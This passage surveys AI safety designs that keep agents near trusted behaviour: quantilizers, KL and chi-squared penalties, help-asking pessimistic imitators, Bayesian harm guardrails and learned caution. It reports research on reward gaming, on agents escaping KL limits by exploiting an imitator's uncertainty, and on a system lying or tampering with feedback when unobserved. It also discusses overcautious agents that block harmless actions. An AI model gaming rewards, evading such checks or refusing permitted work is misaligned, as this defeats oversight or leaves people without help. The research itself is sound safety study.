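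The test is stricter when the agent uses plain values instead of advantages. The same proof works with the baseline's lowest value in place of zero, but the baseline's average under *p* must then equal that lowest value, so *p* can include only scenarios where the baseline is at its worst. In the earlier hedging example, the familiar option was worth 4 in the first scenario and 1 in the second, while the unfamiliar option was worth 0 and 6. The familiar option is at its worst in the second scenario, where the unfamiliar one is better by 5, so a plain maximin agent mixes in the unfamiliar option. If the agent uses advantages over the familiar option instead, the unfamiliar one scores −4 and 5. Any *p* that gives the first scenario a probability of at least 5/9 then satisfies the test, and the agent keeps its baseline.

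Comparing the two options within the same scenario matters. Petrik and colleagues describe a common alternative that accepts a new policy only if its worst possible value is at least as high as the baseline's best. This test is so strict that the baseline can fail it when compared with itself. Their own method, which compares the policies within each scenario, is harder to compute. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general but tractable if the designer knows exactly how the world responds to the baseline.

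### Options that beat the baseline in every listed scenario

If an unfamiliar option has a positive advantage in every scenario, no distribution can satisfy the test, and the agent will leave its baseline, as it sometimes should. For example, in the earlier system that doubles at every step, an agent that probes immediately is always closer to its target after four steps than one that never acts.

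The unfamiliar option can also win because the list of scenarios is too short. Suppose the hospital's new infusion pump beats the old one in every scenario on the list. The agent then buys the new pump, even if it measures its options against the old one. Adding one scenario in which the new pump does worse would be enough to make the agent keep the old one.

A designer could always make the agent keep its baseline by adding a scenario in which every other option is worse. But unless evidence could rule that scenario out, the agent would never improve on the baseline.

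### Finding the cause

The table lists a question and a design choice for each way that worst-case reasoning has led to unfamiliar actions.

| Cause and its effect | Question to ask | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed default: a central bank responds more strongly because doing little is risky | Does the baseline do badly in a scenario where something else does better? | Measure options against the baseline, or find a safer baseline |
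| Learnable uncertainty: a controller probes to learn which way its input works | Could acting now reveal something the agent will need later? | Provide the information from records, simulations or people, and allow only experiments the agent can recover from |
| Regret: a planner gives an innovation to a large share of people | Does the agent count missed gains as losses? | Compare options with the baseline instead of the best option available |
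| Coupled scenarios: an agent hedges with a poorly understood option | Does an unfamiliar option do well where the baseline does badly? | Measure options against the baseline, or take each option's worst case separately |
| High floor: an agent prefers the unknown to a known loss | Can familiar behavior score below the value given to the unknown? | Put the floor below the worst total that the baseline can earn |
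| Shifting reference: the choice depends on which answer has a reward of zero | Would adding a constant to one scenario's rewards change the choice? | Put the zero at a baseline that the data cover well |
| Missing scenarios: an untested option looks safe | How could this option turn out worse than the baseline, and is that on the list? | Widen the uncertainty where data are scarce, and limit unfamiliar actions directly |

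Some of these choices have drawbacks. Measuring against the baseline makes an agent less willing to abandon it, even when it is dangerous. Taking each option's worst case separately removes useful hedges along with unwanted ones.

Missing scenarios are the hardest cause to deal with, because the designer can't check a list against dangers nobody has thought of. Several designs therefore limit how far the agent can depart from familiar behavior, regardless of how the action turns out in its scenarios.

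### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a simple design of this kind, called a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer limits how far it pursues such a goal. It starts with a base distribution *D* of trusted actions, such as what people normally do, ranks the actions by their estimated value, and picks at random from the top share *q*. With *q* at 0.1, it acts as a person would on the best tenth of their days, by its own estimate.

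Picking from the top share can make an action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. If *Q(a)* is the quantilizer's probability of taking action *a*, then for any cost *c(a)* that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

If people's ordinary actions cause a disaster once in a million times, a quantilizer with *q* set to 0.01 causes one at most once in ten thousand times, even if its designer doesn't know what the disaster would be.

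Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes quantilizers as the solution to a maximin problem in which the agent sees only part of what the designer values. The hidden part can only lower an action's value, and it lowers the value of the demonstrators' actions by at most *k* on average. An action that no demonstrator takes could therefore be arbitrarily bad, so the agent never takes it. The best guarantee comes from a quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction *q* of the demonstrators' actions, ranked by visible value. Its average true value is at least its average visible value minus *k*/*q*.

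In an invented example, the demonstrators' visible values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *k* is 0.02.

| Share *q* | Average visible value | Largest hidden loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |

The best choice of *q* here is 0.2, but a designer who watched only the visible value would keep lowering it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that this is tempting because performance seems to improve while the risk grows, possibly until the system suddenly fails. It also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, and notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to build other agents as quantilizers.

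The guarantee depends on the demonstrators' average hidden loss being small because they cause little hidden harm. If hidden effects can also be good, the average could instead be small because large benefits offset large harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits. Carey proves that if hidden effects have no upper or lower limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

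The limit must also apply to whole plans. If an agent picks from the better half of its actions at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence can become about a million times as likely as under the base distribution.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. A car earned reward for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish, a hopping robot earned it for leaning forward instead of for moving, and a pinball player could raise its score by trapping the ball. Agents that maximized these rewards did badly on all three real tasks, and quantilizers did better. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and pinball tasks. Picking from the top 1% clearly helped only on the robot task, even though the guarantee applied only to the pinball task. The quantilizers learned from limited recordings, so they only approximated the distributions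 that the theory assumes.

### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

Developers of language models usually use a softer limit, the KL penalty. If an action has probability ε under the reference policy and the agent makes it certain, the KL divergence is ln(1/ε). For an action that the reference takes once in 22,000 tries, the divergence is about 10 nats. An agent limited to a total of 10 nats could therefore always do something that the reference almost never does. Taking an action that the reference never takes makes the divergence infinite, so no finite limit allows it.

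In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that this protection can fail when the reference is a learned imitation of trusted people. Suppose the people would never take some action, but the imitator is uncertain and gives it a 0.1% probability. An agent that matches the imitator exactly will also take the action 0.1% of the time, so its divergence from the imitator is zero but its divergence from the people is infinite.

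Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every possible computer program as a model of the people it imitates and gives shorter programs a higher starting probability. Each model has a variant that behaves identically until some new event happens, then pursues the agent's reward regardless of the consequences. The variant needs only a few extra instructions, to recognize the event and to search for high-reward actions. If these take Δ bits, its starting probability is at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times that of the original. No amount of data from before the event can distinguish the two. Once the event happens, the agent can follow the variant for the rest of its life with a total penalty of about Δ bits.

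Cohen and Hutter used a similar construction to prove their safety theorem, which shows that a pessimistic agent avoids new events. Here it reduces safety because it loosens the limit on the agent.

More data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen increases over time, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

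They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its budget was 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text). An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The agent used most of its budget at the start to establish the silence, which was then a simple pattern that the reference model predicted would continue. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the untrained model's better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time.

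A teacher would hardly be silent in even one out of 22,000 real conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the model imitating them. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, even though the budget per token was smaller. Developers who check only the average divergence per token could miss this shift toward silence. The experiment doesn't test the whole theorem, because Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator and silence happened to be simple for reasons unrelated to the reward.

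A different penalty can discourage rare behavior more strongly. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends the χ² divergence, which averages the ratio between the agent's probabilities and the reference's, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. If the agent makes a one-in-22,000 action certain, the penalty is about 10 under KL and almost 22,000 under χ². The paper also applies the penalty to the situations the agent ends up in, not only to its actions. A program that gives a diabetic slightly less insulin each time may stay close to the reference in its actions while the patient's blood sugar gradually moves far outside the healthy range.

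Suppose the reward that the agent sees has a correlation *r* with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior. If both gains are in standard deviations of reward under the reference, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{visible gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, a visible gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. With a χ² of 4, the same visible gain no longer guarantees an improvement, because the lower limit on the true gain falls to −0.25. The result also requires that the agent never do anything the reference never does.

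The table gives true rewards from their experiments, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood sugar control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

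The two ways of applying the penalty are equivalent for the language model because it gives a single response. The results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, but a designer who knows only the visible reward couldn't choose the strength this way. The reference must also be good enough to be worth staying close to. If it is a learned imitation, the χ² penalty penalizes exploiting the imitator's uncertainty more heavily but doesn't remove that uncertainty.

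### Asking a human for help

Cohen and colleagues propose making the imitator pessimistic instead. It keeps every model of the trusted people whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of all the models at least as likely as itself. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. In an invented example, one model gives a person a 0.7 probability of turning left and 0.3 of turning right, while another gives 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator uses the lower value for each action, so it turns left 40% of the time, turns right 30% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 30%.

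If the true model is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people do. An agent that stays within a KL budget of the imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the people. Cohen and colleagues summarize the rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The probability of asking for help approaches zero over time, but nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues mention approximating it with an ensemble of models, but are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophes are possible unless there is good reason to think the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. Ruling out everything that people might never do could also stop a very capable system from finding much better methods.

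In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in the worst case, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually if the share of the time it asks for help falls to zero, even if its mentor never causes one. Their proof divides the possible situations into many regions, each with its own safe action, so learning the safe action in one region reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most regions.

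The agent can do better if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern that is learnable in the usual sense, and if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that mostly follows a learned policy. The agent asks for help when its situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. Its extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor falls to zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks for help.

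The share of steps on which the agent asks a question may fall very slowly. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the upper bound on that share over *T* steps shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps with one number and about 4 trillion times as many with ten. This is only an upper bound, so an agent in a simpler environment could become independent much sooner.

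*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. To explain why some help is necessary, it gives the example of two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent cannot tell them apart without further information. The guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they are useful only to the extent that the mentor is safe.

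### Limits on the probability of harm

A designer can also leave the agent unchanged and check each action before it happens. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that rejects an action if its probability of causing harm might be too high. The true probability is unknown, so the guardrail uses the highest estimate from any plausible theory of the world. It selects these theories with the same α rule as the pessimistic imitator.

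Suppose five theories have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and α is 0.1. The guardrail keeps the first three. If the third predicts a 30% chance of harm from some action and the others predict none, the probability-weighted average is 3%. If the guardrail rejects actions with an estimated chance of harm above 10%, it would allow this one based on the average but reject it based on the highest estimate.

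Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds this highest estimate. The result requires the true theory to be among those the guardrail considers, but it holds even if the data change over time or depend on the agent's actions.

The experiment used a game with ten actions, in which an unexpectedly high reward made the machine explode. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the average estimate.

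When the guardrail rejected every action, the game ended. A real system would need something safe to do then. The guardrail compares harm with a fixed limit instead of with the baseline, so if doing nothing is also dangerous, it may leave the agent with no permitted action.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories that fit all the data may still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe actions. They also ask how to stop an agent from finding actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates, since a practical version would use neural networks to estimate the probabilities.

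### An experiment in learned caution

An agent could also work out which action is cautious without being told. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on pictures of handwritten digits. It earned 1 for naming the digit correctly, 0 for a mistake, and always 0.25 for an eleventh action. The researchers thought of this action as asking for help, but they didn't tell the agent that. They then tested the agent on pictures of clothes and letters, without giving it any further rewards.

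The agent uses up to 2,000 neural networks, each trained separately to predict rewards. Their predictions are similar for familiar pictures but can differ for new ones. The agent repeatedly draws *N* networks, averages the predictions of the *k* least favorable to its current policy, and improves the policy against that average. Setting *k* to 1 and *N* to 20 is close to a worst case, while setting both to 10 gives an ordinary average.

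The 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters when it planned for one picture at a time. Agents that followed a single network asked on about 2% of clothing pictures and 1% of letters. Many of the letters the cautious agent didn't ask about, such as *o* and *s*, looked like digits. On familiar digits, all the agents were 96.9% to 99.4% accurate, and the most cautious ones asked for help less than 2% of the time.

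When the 1-of-20 agent planned for all the clothing pictures together, it asked for help on only 29% of them. A network that predicts a bad outcome for one picture may predict a good outcome for another, so the worst networks for the whole collection aren't the worst for each picture. Planning for each picture separately, which is a form of rectangular uncertainty, made the agent much more cautious.

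In another version, the reward for asking depended on a signal showing whether help was available. When help was unavailable, asking was worse than any mistake. The cautious agents never asked in that case, and chose digits for which a mistake carried a smaller penalty, though nobody had told them these were safer. In a driving game, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training, then on the road during the test. The cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while the others kept driving at almost full speed.

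The agent's caution depended on having enough data about the safe action. With noisy rewards and only 1% of the training pictures, greater pessimism didn't make the agent ask for help more often, apparently because the networks hadn't learned that asking always gave a small reward. With 10% of the pictures, greater pessimism did make the agent ask more often. In terms of the test, the agent needs to know its baseline well enough for the alternatives to look worse in some scenario.

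The method assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and is uncertain only about rewards. The version that Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested must also evaluate policies exactly, so it works only for small problems. The designer must still choose *k* and *N*.

### Whether a pessimistic agent can act at all

Michael Cohen has made a broader case for pessimism, based on how it treats ambiguous evidence. Suppose an AI system's training data contain many lies, all of which earned the lowest reward. The system may lose reward for lying, or only when someone notices the lie. An agent that relied on the second explanation might lie whenever it expected to go unnoticed. A pessimistic agent assumes the first explanation when it considers an undetected lie, because that explanation predicts a lower reward. The same reasoning applies to tampering with the feedback, and the designer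 doesn't have to describe every kind of lie or tampering in advance.

The main objection is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent can be left with nothing to choose, because some plausible model predicts disaster from each action. The exploding game is a small example, in which the guardrail with the strongest guarantee blocked nearly everything. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge an extreme case, in which the pessimistic imitator gives every action a probability of zero.

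Cohen accepts that this could happen and offers several remedies. More data can show that ordinary actions are harmless, which makes the alarming models less plausible. A mentor can act when the agent won't. The agent can also be pessimistic about one question, such as whether it is lying, and use ordinary averages for everything else. Cohen argues that if these remedies all fail, an agent that does too little is better than one that causes a catastrophe.

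The results with digits and clothes support the first remedy, since the agent lost little accuracy on pictures like those it had trained on. But the agent in the exploding game had no such safe experience to learn from, and neither would an agent doing something that nobody has done before. Doing too little is also safe only when the default is safe. A car that stops in the middle of a motorway, or a controller that leaves an unstable system alone, can cause the disaster that caution was meant to prevent.

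Limiting pessimism to particular questions should make an agent more useful, but the designer then has to decide which questions matter and provide examples of the right answers. An agent that is pessimistic only about lying, for example, may be careless about other harms.
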